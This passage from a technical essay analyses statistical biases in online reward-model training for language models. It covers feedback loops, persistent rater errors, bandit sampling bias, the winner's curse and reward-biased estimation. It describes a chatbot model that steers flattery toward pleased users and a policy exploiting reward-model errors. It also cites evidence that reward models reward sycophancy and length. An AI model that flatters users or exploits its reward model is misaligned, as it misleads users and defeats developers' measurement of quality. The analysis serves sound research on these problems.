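$$\hat\theta - \theta_* \approx \Big[\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,z_t z_t^\top\Big]^{-1}\sum_t \varepsilon_t z_t, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\theta_*^\top z_t).$$

The matrix in brackets measures how much paired responses have differed in each direction of feature space. It has no inverse if, for instance, both responses in every pair are equally formal, because formality then cancels out of every comparison.

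Zhang and colleagues prove a precise version for their own recursive estimator. With bounded inputs that may depend on past data, and fresh noise of a known distribution whose density stays above a positive floor, the squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{\log n}{\lambda_{\min}\big(\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\phi_i^\top\big)},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue, measures the total variation in the direction that has varied least. This total only has to grow faster than $\log n$. Suppose that pairs differing in formality become rarer, with a chance of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. A million steps still supply about 2,000 of them, and the estimate converges. If the chance is $1/t$, a million steps supply about 14, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

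Similar results exist for preference data. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that ranks whole language models with a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on the prompt. At first the algorithm sometimes picks a pair at random. Later it always picks the model with the highest estimated score for the current prompt and compares it with a randomly chosen opponent. Its data therefore depend heavily on its own past estimates, yet the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Lu and colleagues assume fresh errors outright, meaning that the outcome is independent of the past given the prompt and the pair. They also need prompts that vary in every feature direction, and every model must be the best choice for a reasonable share of prompts. The random prompts and opponents supply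 outside variation, as a reference signal does in a control loop.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use past estimates to choose both which pair to ask about and which judge to ask, and the maximum likelihood estimate still converges. The argument also holds when judges differ in reliability, provided the model accounts for this. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a factor $s$ for the judge's reliability, which is negative for a judge who tends to pick the worse answer. The gradient term becomes $(Y_t - \sigma(s\,\theta^\top z_t))\,s\,z_t$. Because $s$ is fixed before the judgement, the term still has mean zero at the true parameter value. Their analysis assumes independent samples, but this step also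 holds when past estimates affect which data are collected.

### Limits of the guarantee

Convergence describes very large samples. It leaves room for bias in small ones, and adaptive sampling does produce such bias.

The guarantee also requires a well-specified model. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that if the fixed features can't express people's preferences, the estimated rewards may be systematically wrong. The estimates then depend on which pairs the policy supplies, as they did for the judges with inconsistent preferences. Developers usually train the features together with the final layer. The gradient at the true parameters still has mean zero, because the only change to the derivation is that the derivative of the reward difference replaces $z_t$. But convergence no longer follows, because a neural network's likelihood can have many peaks, and many parameter settings can fit equally well.

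Finally, the developer may use past judgements to choose which comparisons to ask about, but may not decide whether to keep a judgement based on its result. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1, and the developer discards half of the judgements that contradict the reward model's current preference for A, presuming they are mistakes. The share of judgements favouring A rises from 73% to 84%, and the estimated gap settles at 1.69. The original errors were fresh, but those left after filtering no longer average to zero.

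### How fresh are human errors?

People can give different answers to the same question on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the pairs were equally hard and nobody declared a tie, judges who picked the better response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would be expected to repeat their choices at this rate, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

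The figure is rough because it comes from only ten people, and it doesn't show how long an error lasts. An error that disappears within three days may still last an afternoon, which matters to a developer that updates its model as often as Cursor does. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes an error of this slower kind, in which annotators increasingly prefer validating replies the longer they are exposed to the content they rate. Testing this would require records of individual raters, which companies keep private.

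Other differences between judges do persist. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the outputs of eight systems on the same 290 items. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so one of them was far more generous than the others. The variance between these averages is 0.58, close to the 0.64 that remains after allowing for differences between items, systems and raters. Generosity therefore varied about as much as the remaining noise in this study, but three raters are too few to estimate reliably how much it varies in general.

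### How flattery gets credit it hasn't earned

Persistent generosity is enough to reproduce the control engineers' bias. Imagine a chatbot whose users rate each reply with a number. A user's rating is

$$y_t = g + 0\cdot u_t + e_t,$$

where $g$ is the user's generosity, $u_t$ is the amount of flattery in the reply and $e_t$ is fresh rating noise. Generosity varies between users with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Flattery has no effect on ratings, so its true coefficient is zero.

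The chatbot gives more flattery to users who seem pleased. It sets the next dose to the user's last rating plus some random variation $w$, also of variance 1:

$$u_{t+1} = y_t + w_{t+1}.$$

Both quantities are measured from their averages, so a negative dose means less flattery than usual. A developer now pools the data from many users and regresses ratings on flattery. The estimated coefficient converges to

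$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_{t+1},u_{t+1})}{\mathrm{Var}(u_{t+1})} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+\mathrm{Var}(w)} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Generous users give high ratings, receive more flattery because of them, and keep giving high ratings. This makes each unit of flattery appear to raise a rating by 0.33. The delay between a rating and the flattery that follows doesn't remove this bias, because users are equally generous before and after it.

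| Variance of generosity | Variance of rating noise | Variance of random variation | Apparent effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.08 |

The second row is the white-noise case. The chatbot still adapts to past ratings, but the part of a rating that it responds to carries no information about the next rating.

As with the plant, the wrong model predicts better than the right one inside the loop. Its average squared error is 1.67, compared with 2 for the right model, which gives flattery no credit. If the developer instead assigned flattery at random with the same overall variance, the wrong model's error would rise to 2.33 and the right model's would stay at 2.

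Acting on the mistaken estimate corrects it only slightly. If the developer believes the estimate and raises everyone's dose of flattery by 2 units, ratings don't change, which is evidence that flattery doesn't raise them. But a regression on the new data alone still gives 0.33, because every dose has moved by the same amount. Pooling equal amounts of old and new data lowers the estimate to 0.25.

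The developer can correct the bias by modeling the persistent error, as the engineer did by adding a parameter for the noise. If the regression includes the user's previous rating, that rating gets a coefficient of 0.5 and flattery gets zero. The standard likelihood for reward models has no such term, and adding one requires a record of who gave which rating. The developer can also correct the bias by using the random variation $w$ as an instrumental variable.

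The example also depends on the chatbot adapting to the user whose ratings it will receive next, such as through personalisation or a memory of past conversations. A policy that learns from thousands of anonymous annotators and treats them all alike adapts to their average, so one annotator's generosity hardly affects it. In that setting, the errors to worry about are those that many annotators share for a while, such as a common misreading of new annotation guidelines.

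### What comparisons cancel and what they leave

Comparing replies shown together removes this particular bias. Suppose the chatbot shows the user two replies at once, each with its own random variation in flattery. The user's generosity raises both ratings equally, so it cancels from their difference. The user's last rating raises the flattery in both replies equally, so they differ in flattery only by the random amount $w_A - w_B$. The estimated effect of flattery is then zero, which is correct.

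Developers who have only single ratings might try to imitate side-by-side comparison by subtracting each user's average, but this works less well because the average includes ratings that influenced later doses. With $T$ ratings per user and many users, the estimate converges to $-1/(2T)$, so flattery appears slightly harmful, by 0.25 per unit with two ratings per user and by 0.05 with ten. Side-by-side comparison also avoids this problem, which is a reason to prefer it to star ratings or signals from ordinary use whenever a product adapts to its users.

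Differences in users' tastes don't cancel out. Suppose half of the users like flattery, with a reward gap of 1 in favour of a flattering reply over a plain one, and half dislike it, with a gap of −1. In the first round, every user compares a flattering reply with a plain one. The flattering reply wins 73% of the time among users who like flattery and 27% among those who dislike it, so it wins 50% overall. A Bradley-Terry model with one reward function for all users correctly estimates the average effect as zero.

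In the second round, the chatbot offers a choice between a flattering and a plain reply only to users who picked the flattering one in the first round. The other users get two plain replies, so their choices carry no information about flattery. Of the users still offered flattery, 73% like it, so the flattering reply wins $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or 61%, of the time. Data from the second round alone give flattery a reward of 0.43, and data from both rounds together give 0.14. If the chatbot applies the same rule again, the third round alone gives 0.74. Adding more users doesn't remove the bias, because the users who see flattery are no longer typical.

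In the derivation's terms, the errors are fresh relative to each user's own reward function but not relative to the shared one. A user who chose flattery last time is likely to choose it again, so the user's past choices predict the error. *Two Emojis of Difference* gives evidence that tastes differ persistently in this way. Its three raters disagreed about which systems were better far more than residual noise could explain, so much so that the differences between systems were no longer statistically significant once the analysis treated the raters as a sample from a larger population.

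Users' preferences can also be correlated with the text they judge without a feedback loop. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse preference data using causal inference, with the prompt and two responses as the treatment and the user's judgement as the outcome. Their central assumption is that nothing unobserved affects both the text and the judgement. This assumption fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and like jargon more than other people do, so a reward model may overestimate how much everyone else likes it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for the user characteristics that affect both the text and the judgement. A policy that adapts to its users adds another source of confounding, because their past choices also affect which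 text they see.

### Errors that belong to the judge

A judge's fixed liking for long answers is a different problem. Let $\theta_{\text{want}}$ describe the preferences the developer wants to capture, and suppose that judges behave according to $\theta_{\text{want}} + b$, where $b$ is an extra liking for length. The derivation still holds, but the true parameter is now $\theta_{\text{want}} + b$, because $b$ is part of the system being modeled (the "plant" in control terms). The reward model therefore converges on what judges do, including the part the developer regards as a mistake.

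Choosing responses at random, without regard to past judgements, would separate the two kinds of error. It would remove flattery's false credit, which the loop had produced, but the preference for length would remain. Added excitation, instruments and better noise models would not remove that preference either, because they all aim to estimate the plant accurately, and an accurate estimate of this plant includes $b$.

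Much of the evidence on flawed reward models concerns fixed errors of this sort. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines how preference models rely too much on length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, and links this to their training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies showing that human annotators reward sycophancy and that longer answers win too often in preference data. In one of those studies, a language model applying only the principle of preferring length reproduced about 57% of the human choices in two public collections. AI judges also favour long answers, though not in quite the same way as people.

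It can be hard to tell whether such a preference is an error. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of legal work of different quality and preferred the better piece 66.9% of the time. Assuming that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the preference advantage above chance was associated with length. But good legal work often has to discuss exceptions and details, so some of the length may be part of the quality, and analyzing the loop can't determine how much of it the developer should want.

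To remove $b$, developers have to change the judges, their instructions or the data, and they can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. An older model preferred long answers. The makers of several newer models had curated the data to remove that preference, and those models sometimes chose short wrong answers over long correct ones.

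A product can have both kinds of error at once. If users like flattery somewhat and the system also flatters those who are already pleased, the reward model's estimate combines a real preference with a spurious one. The developer could remove the spurious part by randomly varying how much the system flatters users, but would still have to decide whether to reward the real part, based on what the product is for.

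### Does training a policy have a plant?

In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (May 2026), Liu, Ram and colleagues explicitly apply the control analogy to language models. They train several models at once on the same prompts and compare ways of sharing experience. With pooling, each model also learns from the others' responses. With shared statistics, the models exchange only their rewards. With success transfer, a model receives another's correct answer only if all its own attempts at that prompt have failed.

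In an appendix, Liu, Ram and colleagues set out the closed-loop equations and show that feedback makes the input correlate with the noise. They compare pooling responses as if the learner had written them all to using an open-loop estimator on closed-loop data. They argue that sharing statistics reduces noise but adds no excitation, since no model receives a new kind of response. They liken a transferred success to a reference signal because it comes from outside the learner's own loop.

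The experiments fit these parallels but don't test them. When two small Qwen models trained on mathematics problems, success transfer matched or beat separate training at almost every checkpoint, while pooling lowered average accuracy. Liu, Ram and colleagues trained each configuration once. They used a program to check the answers and had no learned reward model, so there was no human judging error that could correlate with the responses. The problem in pooling that the appendix calls endogeneity is mainly a mismatch between the policy that wrote the responses and the policy treated as their source in the update. This is the problem of a policy that has moved away from the data, and it would exist even with perfect rewards.

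Liu, Ram and colleagues also raise an objection to their own analogy. Engineers who identify a system estimate a plant that already exists, but reinforcement learning builds a policy rather than estimating a fixed one. They conclude that the control results offer a way of thinking about data under feedback, not a literal model of the training, and that adaptive control, in which the controller changes as it learns, is a closer analogy.

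This objection is much weaker for reward models. When a fixed group of judges with fixed instructions compares two answers to a question, the probability that one of the judges prefers the first answer doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers or why the developer asked about them. Two laboratories with very different policies should therefore get the same result, apart from sampling noise, if they show the same pair to the same judges. The reward model estimates this probability, so it has a plant in the full sense. So does the reward implied by a policy trained with direct preference optimisation.

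Online RLHF as a whole is then adaptive control, in which the reward model estimates the plant and the policy acts on that estimate. The objection carries somewhat more weight when the judges change. Vendors replace annotators and developers rewrite guidelines, so later judgements may come from a somewhat different plant. If the policy changes its judges' preferences, or a model related to the policy supplies the labels, the plant changes with the controller, and the assumption behind the classical results fails.

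## What goes wrong when options that look good are sampled more often?

Even when each label's error is independent, a reward model trained on limited data can underrate a kind of response whose early scores were too low by chance. The policy then produces more of the kinds that have scored well so far, which leaves the reward model with less data to correct the low estimate.

Suppose a policy sometimes opens its answers with a summary, and judges prefer these answers to plain ones exactly half the time. The developer collects ten comparisons. If the summaries win at least five, the policy keeps using them and the developer collects 90 more. Otherwise, the policy drops them.

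| First ten comparisons | Chance | Average win rate after ten | Average final win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five wins | 62% | 60% | 51% |
| Fewer than five wins | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| Both cases together | 100% | 50% | 44% |

After a lucky start, 90 further comparisons bring the estimated win rate almost back to the true 50%, but a low estimate from an unlucky start is never corrected. The final estimate therefore averages 44%, even though every judgement was a fair coin toss and no error carried over to the next comparison.

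### Why each option's average is too low

Statisticians study this problem with multi-armed bandits, a model of repeated choice named after slot machines, in which an experimenter picks one of several options at each step and sees a noisy result. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the average result recorded for every option is too low, in expectation, if the rule for picking options meets two conditions:

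- Exploit: if the rule would pick an option at its present average, it would also pick it at a higher average, with everything else unchanged, including the number of samples.
- Independence of Irrelevant Options: when the rule doesn't pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

With only two options, Exploit is enough. Many common rules meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest average, and the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which does the same except that it picks at random a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Upper-confidence-bound rules, which add a bonus for options with few samples, can meet them too, so a bonus for exploring doesn't by itself remove the bias. The bias is zero only if an option's results have no effect on how often it is sampled.

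A formula for the bias comes from Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* Let $N$ be the number of times the experimenter samples an option, $S$ the sum of the results, $\hat\mu = S/N$ their average and $\mu$ the true mean. With fresh errors, $E[S] = \mu E[N]$, even when past results determine $N$. Since $S = \hat\mu N$,

$$\mu E[N] = E[\hat\mu N] = E[\hat\mu]E[N] + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N),$$

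and therefore

$$E[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}.$$

If higher averages tend to come with larger samples, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. This bias is compatible with the earlier result that every term of the likelihood's gradient has mean zero. The errors sum to zero on average, but the experimenter divides their sum by a count that depends on the errors.

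### Three draws from two coins

Nie and colleagues work out the smallest interesting case. Two options each give 1 or 0, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The experimenter draws once from each, then draws a third time from whichever did better, choosing option 1 if they tie. The biases are

$$\text{bias}_1 = -\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2, \qquad \text{bias}_2 = -\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

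When both means are 0.5, the first two draws have four equally likely outcomes:

| First draws (option 1, option 2) | Third draw goes to | Expected average, option 1 | Expected average, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Option 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Option 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Option 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | Option 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each of the last two columns averages 0.4375, so both options have a bias of −0.0625. The formula for option 1 comes from comparing the greedy rule with one that always gives option 1 the third draw, which would leave its average unbiased. The greedy rule gives the third draw to option 2 only when option 1 gave 0 and option 2 gave 1, which has probability $(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. In that case option 1's average stays at 0, whereas another draw would have raised it to $\mu_1/2$ in expectation.

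Reward models estimate differences between responses, so a bias that lowers every score equally would do no harm. Here the two biases cancel when both means are 0.5, but not in general. With means of 0.5 and 0.8, the biases are −0.10 and −0.04, and the estimated gap averages 0.36 instead of 0.30. If the means are swapped so that option 1 is better, the estimated gap averages 0.285. Adaptive sampling can therefore exaggerate or understate a difference.

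### How large the bias gets

Nie and colleagues simulated two normally distributed options with means of 1.0 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After eight draws, the bias under the greedy rule was −0.29, larger in size than the 0.25 difference between the means. After 1,000 draws it was still −0.20, because the greedy rule can abandon an option after a few bad results and never return to it. They also ran a simulation with five options and 100 draws 10,000 times, and counted how many of the five averages fell below the true values in each run. Three or more were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the rule, compared with the 50% expected if the averages were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

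The bias also depends on how far an option is behind the leader. An option far behind won't get many more samples whatever its next result is, so its results hardly affect its sample size. The bias is worst at intermediate distances, where one bad result can make an option lose its place. Nie and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that fits their plots, not as a theorem.

More data shrinks the bias under any rule that keeps sampling every option, but sometimes no faster than it shrinks the random error. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg et al., 2019) describes an experiment with $T$ draws from two identical options of variance 1. The experimenter splits the first half of the draws evenly, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever option has the higher average. Each option's final average has a bias of about $-0.27/\sqrt{T}$ and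 a standard deviation of about $1.5/\sqrt{T}$, so the bias remains about 18% of the standard deviation as $T$ grows.

### The winner's curse

The theorem seems to conflict with the winner's curse, a better-known bias in the opposite direction. When someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high because luck helped it rank first.

Both biases are present in the three-draw example. With both means at 0.5, the average for each option is 0.4375, but the average is 0.6875 for the option that leads at the end and 0.1875 for the one that trails. Results about a fixed option include both the runs in which it leads and those in which it trails, whereas results about the leader always concern an option that has done well, which may differ from run to run.

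Shin and colleagues consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the theorem covers only a fixed option at a fixed time. They distinguish three ways results can influence an experiment. Sampling promising options more often biases averages downwards, while stopping when results look good and choosing to report the option that looks best both bias them upwards. The effect of stopping can be large. If a developer compares two equally good models until the new one first wins, the new model's recorded win rate will average 69%.

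When all three act together, the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Shin and colleagues worked it out for lil'UCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that searches for the best option and stops once one option has received enough of the samples. The average of the option it reports is always too high in expectation, whatever the distributions of the results. An organisation that deploys this option should expect it to do worse than it did in the experiment.

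A year later, *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) extended the analysis to options that lose. One of its examples is sequential halving, which samples all the options equally, discards the worse half and repeats until one is left. Each option's average is too low overall and when the option loses, but too high when it wins. The paper also considered a test that samples two options in turn until one is clearly ahead. The estimated difference between them is biased towards whichever option the test selects, even if the two are identical.

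### Which bias a trained policy meets

A policy trained on a reward model is subject to the winner's curse, because training makes the highest-scoring responses more likely, and their scores tend to be too high. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy may exploit a reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Random errors are enough to cause this. If a reward model scores 16 equally good responses with independent normal errors, it overrates the top one by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 responses, the figure is 3.2.

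The usual KL penalty limits the effect without removing it. Suppose the errors on responses from the reference policy are normal with standard deviation $s$ and unrelated to the true rewards. Because the optimal policy weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, the average error on its own responses becomes

$$\frac{E[\varepsilon\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}]}{E[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}]} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}.$$

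With $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$, the reward model overrates the policy's output by 0.4 on average, or two standard deviations.

The downward bias affects responses that the policy has stopped producing. In the summary example, styles that the policy kept using after the first ten comparisons ended with an average measured win rate of 51%, while those it dropped stayed at 34%, although every style's true win rate was 50%. Both errors make the policy's current responses look better than the alternatives, and the underestimate can become permanent if the policy never produces those alternatives again.

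Online collection reduces the overestimate because it keeps gathering judgements on the responses the policy favours. In the three-draw example, choosing the third draw's option without looking at the results would leave the leader's average at 0.75. The greedy rule lowers it to 0.6875 because it gives the extra draw to an option that may have scored well by luck. With offline collection, no new judgements correct the scores of the responses the policy favours.

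None of these studies measured the downward bias in a large reward model, so it is harder to say how much it matters there. The theorem is about separate averages, whereas a neural network shares information between similar responses, so judgements of other styles could partly correct the score of a style that is rarely sampled. The bias should be worst for rare kinds of response early in training, when a few judgements determine whether the policy keeps producing them.

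### Three corrections

The simplest correction is to hold out data. Each time the rule picks an option, the experimenter takes two samples, uses one to guide later picks, and keeps the other for the final estimate. The held-out samples did not influence the picks, so their average is unbiased, but it uses only half of the data.

A conditional likelihood uses all the data to find the true means that best explain the results, given the order in which the rule picked the options. An option that the rule stopped picking early probably had bad luck, so the method raises its estimate. The analyst has to know the rule exactly. Nie and colleagues also had to add random noise to the scores that the rule compares, because the likelihood is badly behaved when the rule is deterministic.

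The third correction weights each result by the inverse of the probability of sampling it. Let $e_t$ be the probability, given the past, that the experimenter samples the option at step $t$, $I_t$ an indicator that is 1 if this happens, and $Y_t$ the result. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{IPW}} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \frac{I_t\,Y_t}{e_t}, \qquad E\!\left[\frac{I_tY_t}{e_t}\,\Big|\,\text{past}\right] = \frac{e_t\,\mu}{e_t} = \mu.$$

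This estimator is unbiased because it divides by the fixed number $T$ rather than by a count that depends on the results. It fails if $e_t$ is ever zero, as happens under a purely greedy rule.

Nie and colleagues compared the corrections on their two normal options after 16 draws with an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, where $\epsilon$ was 0.1:

| Estimate | Size of bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
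| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Held-out data | 0 in theory | 0.47 |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0 in theory | 0.93 |
| Conditional likelihood | Below 0.01 | 0.20 |

If the size of the error matters but not its direction, the plain average did better than two of the three corrections. The conditional likelihood did best, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the added noise also made the rule sample neglected options more often, and some of the improvement would have come from that better data.

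Inverse-probability weighting produces such large errors because a few results get large weights. In the experiment with the 90% split, an option that falls behind has a 10% chance of being sampled at each later step, so each of its later results counts ten times. The variance of its estimate is $6/T$, compared with $1.56/T$ for an option that moves ahead. Which variance applies depends on chance, so the estimate doesn't follow a normal distribution, and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

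Hadad and colleagues fix this by weighting the results a second time. In the simplest version, the extra weight is proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$, which makes every step contribute equally to the variance. They also subtract a running estimate of the option's mean to reduce the noise. The result has a small bias that disappears as the data grow, and dividing it by its estimated standard error gives a quantity that is approximately normal. The method requires known sampling probabilities that shrink more slowly than $1/t$, and independent results from a distribution that doesn't change. In simulations of up to 100,000 steps, the intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for an option with only about 50 samples.

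Neither set of weights removes the winner's curse. Even if every option's estimate is unbiased, the highest estimate is still too high on average. Held-out data removes the curse, provided the held-out judgements play no part in choosing the winner. A developer can get such data by having judges compare the trained policy's responses with a baseline and keeping those comparisons out of the reward model's training data.

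### Confidence intervals for adaptively collected preferences

Recent work extends these methods from single results to comparisons, mostly to rank language models. Lu and colleagues proved that their ranking algorithm's score estimates are approximately normal in large samples. This allows confidence intervals that use all the comparisons, including those from the algorithm's later exploitation stage. Their theory assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that scores are linear in the prompt's features.

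Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that Bradley-Terry is correct. They define the target as the scores that would fit best if every pair of models were compared equally often, and weight each human judgement by the inverse of the probability of choosing its pair. Their method, PP-Rank, also uses an AI judge's predictions on prompts that no human has judged, and corrects them with the human data. The guarantee requires that:

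- every pair always has at least some fixed probability of selection;
- the selection probabilities settle down over time;
- the platform chooses each pair before seeing the judgement;
- prompts and preferences come from a population that doesn't change.

They tested the method on ten language models, with 10,000 comparisons per trial and a reward model in place of human judges. Each interval should contain the true score gap between two models 90% of the time. The table shows how often the intervals did so for the worst of the 45 pairs. Under every rule, the platform chose a pair at random for one comparison in ten.

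| Rule for the other comparisons | Human data, unweighted | Human data, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the current top five | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| 2024 rule of Arena, a public leaderboard | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 88% |

PP-Rank's mean squared error was 30% to 36% lower than that of the estimate from the weighted human data. Intervals based on the AI judge alone had zero coverage under all four rules.

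The unweighted intervals probably fail more because of misspecification than because of unlucky starts, since the simulated preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. With more data, the bias that Nie and colleagues describe would fade, but the unweighted estimates would still converge to the wrong scores. The weights address both problems.

Adaptive sampling can still be worthwhile. In a separate test, Sargent and colleagues identified the best of the ten models with confidence in 38% of trials when they chose pairs uniformly, and in 52% when they concentrated on models not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best. Adding the AI judge's predictions raised the success rate to 74%. The intervals they use for ranking cover every pair at once, so they remain valid for whichever model comes first, which also addresses the winner's curse.

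These methods estimate a few scores, each from hundreds of comparisons or more, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Any particular long response is also so improbable that the inverse of its probability is useless as a weight. A developer could still use these methods for narrower questions, such as whether judges like opening summaries, by having the policy include a summary with a known probability that is always above zero.

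## Can a reward model fit all its data and still leave the policy stuck?

It can, if the policy stops producing the responses that would show that the model is wrong. Suppose a policy can write two kinds of answer, and a judge marks each answer as a success or a failure. Plain answers succeed half the time, which the developer knows from long experience. Answers with a worked example succeed 70% of the time, but the developer has to learn this from the data. The developer tries worked examples twice, then always uses whichever kind has the higher estimated success rate.

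With probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, both worked examples fail. Their estimated success rate is then zero, so the policy writes only plain answers, which continue to succeed half the time, as the developer expects. The estimates fit every judgement in the data, yet the success rate is 20 percentage points lower than it could be. A million more judgements won't reveal this, because they will all concern plain answers. A later run of failures can have the same effect. If the developer breaks ties in favour of worked examples, the policy permanently stops writing them in 31% of cases.

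The developer needs a reason to try worked examples again, and control theorists found a way to build one into the estimate itself.

### What certainty equivalence learns

Certainty equivalence means acting as if the current best estimate were the truth. Developers do this whenever they fit a reward model by maximum likelihood and train a policy to score well on it. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces the theory to Mandl, who proved in 1974 that this approach finds the true parameters, provided that any two candidate parameters predict different outcomes for every action in every situation. Any action the controller takes then helps to tell the candidates apart. The example breaks this condition because plain answers succeed equally often whether worked examples are excellent or useless.

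Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without the condition, the estimates still converge, but the limit is only guaranteed to predict correctly what happens under the policy it leads to. The same ambiguity arose when two different plants fitted one set of records, but there the controller was fixed in advance. Under certainty equivalence, the controller depends on the estimate, so a wrong estimate can prevent the system from producing the data that would correct it.

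Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that this error has a direction. Let $J(\theta,\pi)$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ if the parameters were $\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the highest average reward that any policy could earn under $\theta$. Write $\theta_*$ for the true parameters, $\bar\theta$ for the limit of the estimates, and $\bar\pi$ for the policy that is best under $\bar\theta$. Then

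$$J(\bar\theta) = J(\bar\theta,\bar\pi) = J(\theta_*,\bar\pi) \le J(\theta_*).$$

The first equality holds because $\bar\pi$ is the best policy under $\bar\theta$. The second holds because $\bar\theta$ predicts the results of $\bar\pi$ correctly, so the policy's predicted and actual rewards are equal. The inequality holds because some other policy may do better in reality. In the example, the four quantities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7.

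Maximum likelihood can therefore settle on parameters that underestimate the best achievable reward, but not on parameters that overestimate it. If the developer believed that worked examples succeeded 90% of the time, the policy would write them, and the estimate would fall to 70%. If the developer believed the figure was 30%, the policy would avoid them, and the estimate wouldn't change. The winner's curse can cause overestimates, but continued sampling removes them.

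### Tilting the estimate towards higher rewards

Kumar and Becker's remedy was to tilt the estimate the other way. Where $L_t(\theta)$ is the likelihood of the data so far, they chose

$$\hat\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta \big[\log L_t(\theta) + \alpha(t)\,J(\theta)\big], \qquad \alpha(t)\to\infty, \quad \frac{\alpha(t)}{t}\to 0,$$

and then used the policy that is best under $\hat\theta_t$. This is reward-biased estimation. Among parameters that fit about equally well, it prefers those under which a higher reward is achievable.

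The example shows why $\alpha$ has to grow without bound. Let $b$ be the success rate of worked examples. After two failures, the quantity to maximise is

$$2\log(1-b) + \alpha\max(0.5,\,b).$$

While $\alpha$ is below about 10.7, the best choice is $b=0$ and the policy stays with plain answers. Above that, the best choice jumps to $b = 1-2/\alpha$, which is about 0.81 at the threshold, and the policy tries another worked example. With $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$, the switch happens at about the 115th answer. If the developer capped $\alpha$ at 10, the policy would never switch, and a higher cap would fail after a longer run of bad luck.

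The tilt must also grow more slowly than the data. Suppose that worked examples really succeed only 40% of the time and that $\alpha(t)=t$. After a long run of worked examples, the quantity to maximise, per answer, is

$$0.4\log b + 0.6\log(1-b) + \max(0.5,\,b),$$

which is greatest at $b=\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. The policy would go on writing worked examples indefinitely, even though plain answers are better, because the tilt grows as fast as the evidence against it.

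These two conditions do separate jobs in the proof, as Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, explain. Because $\alpha(t)/t$ goes to zero, the likelihood eventually dominates, so the limit still predicts the results of its own policy and $J(\bar\theta)\le J(\theta_*)$ as before. The growth of $\alpha$ supplies the opposite inequality. Since $\hat\theta_t$ maximises the tilted objective, it does at least as well on it as the truth, and rearranging gives

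$$J(\theta_*) - J(\hat\theta_t) \le \frac{\log L_t(\hat\theta_t) - \log L_t(\theta_*)}{\alpha(t)}.$$

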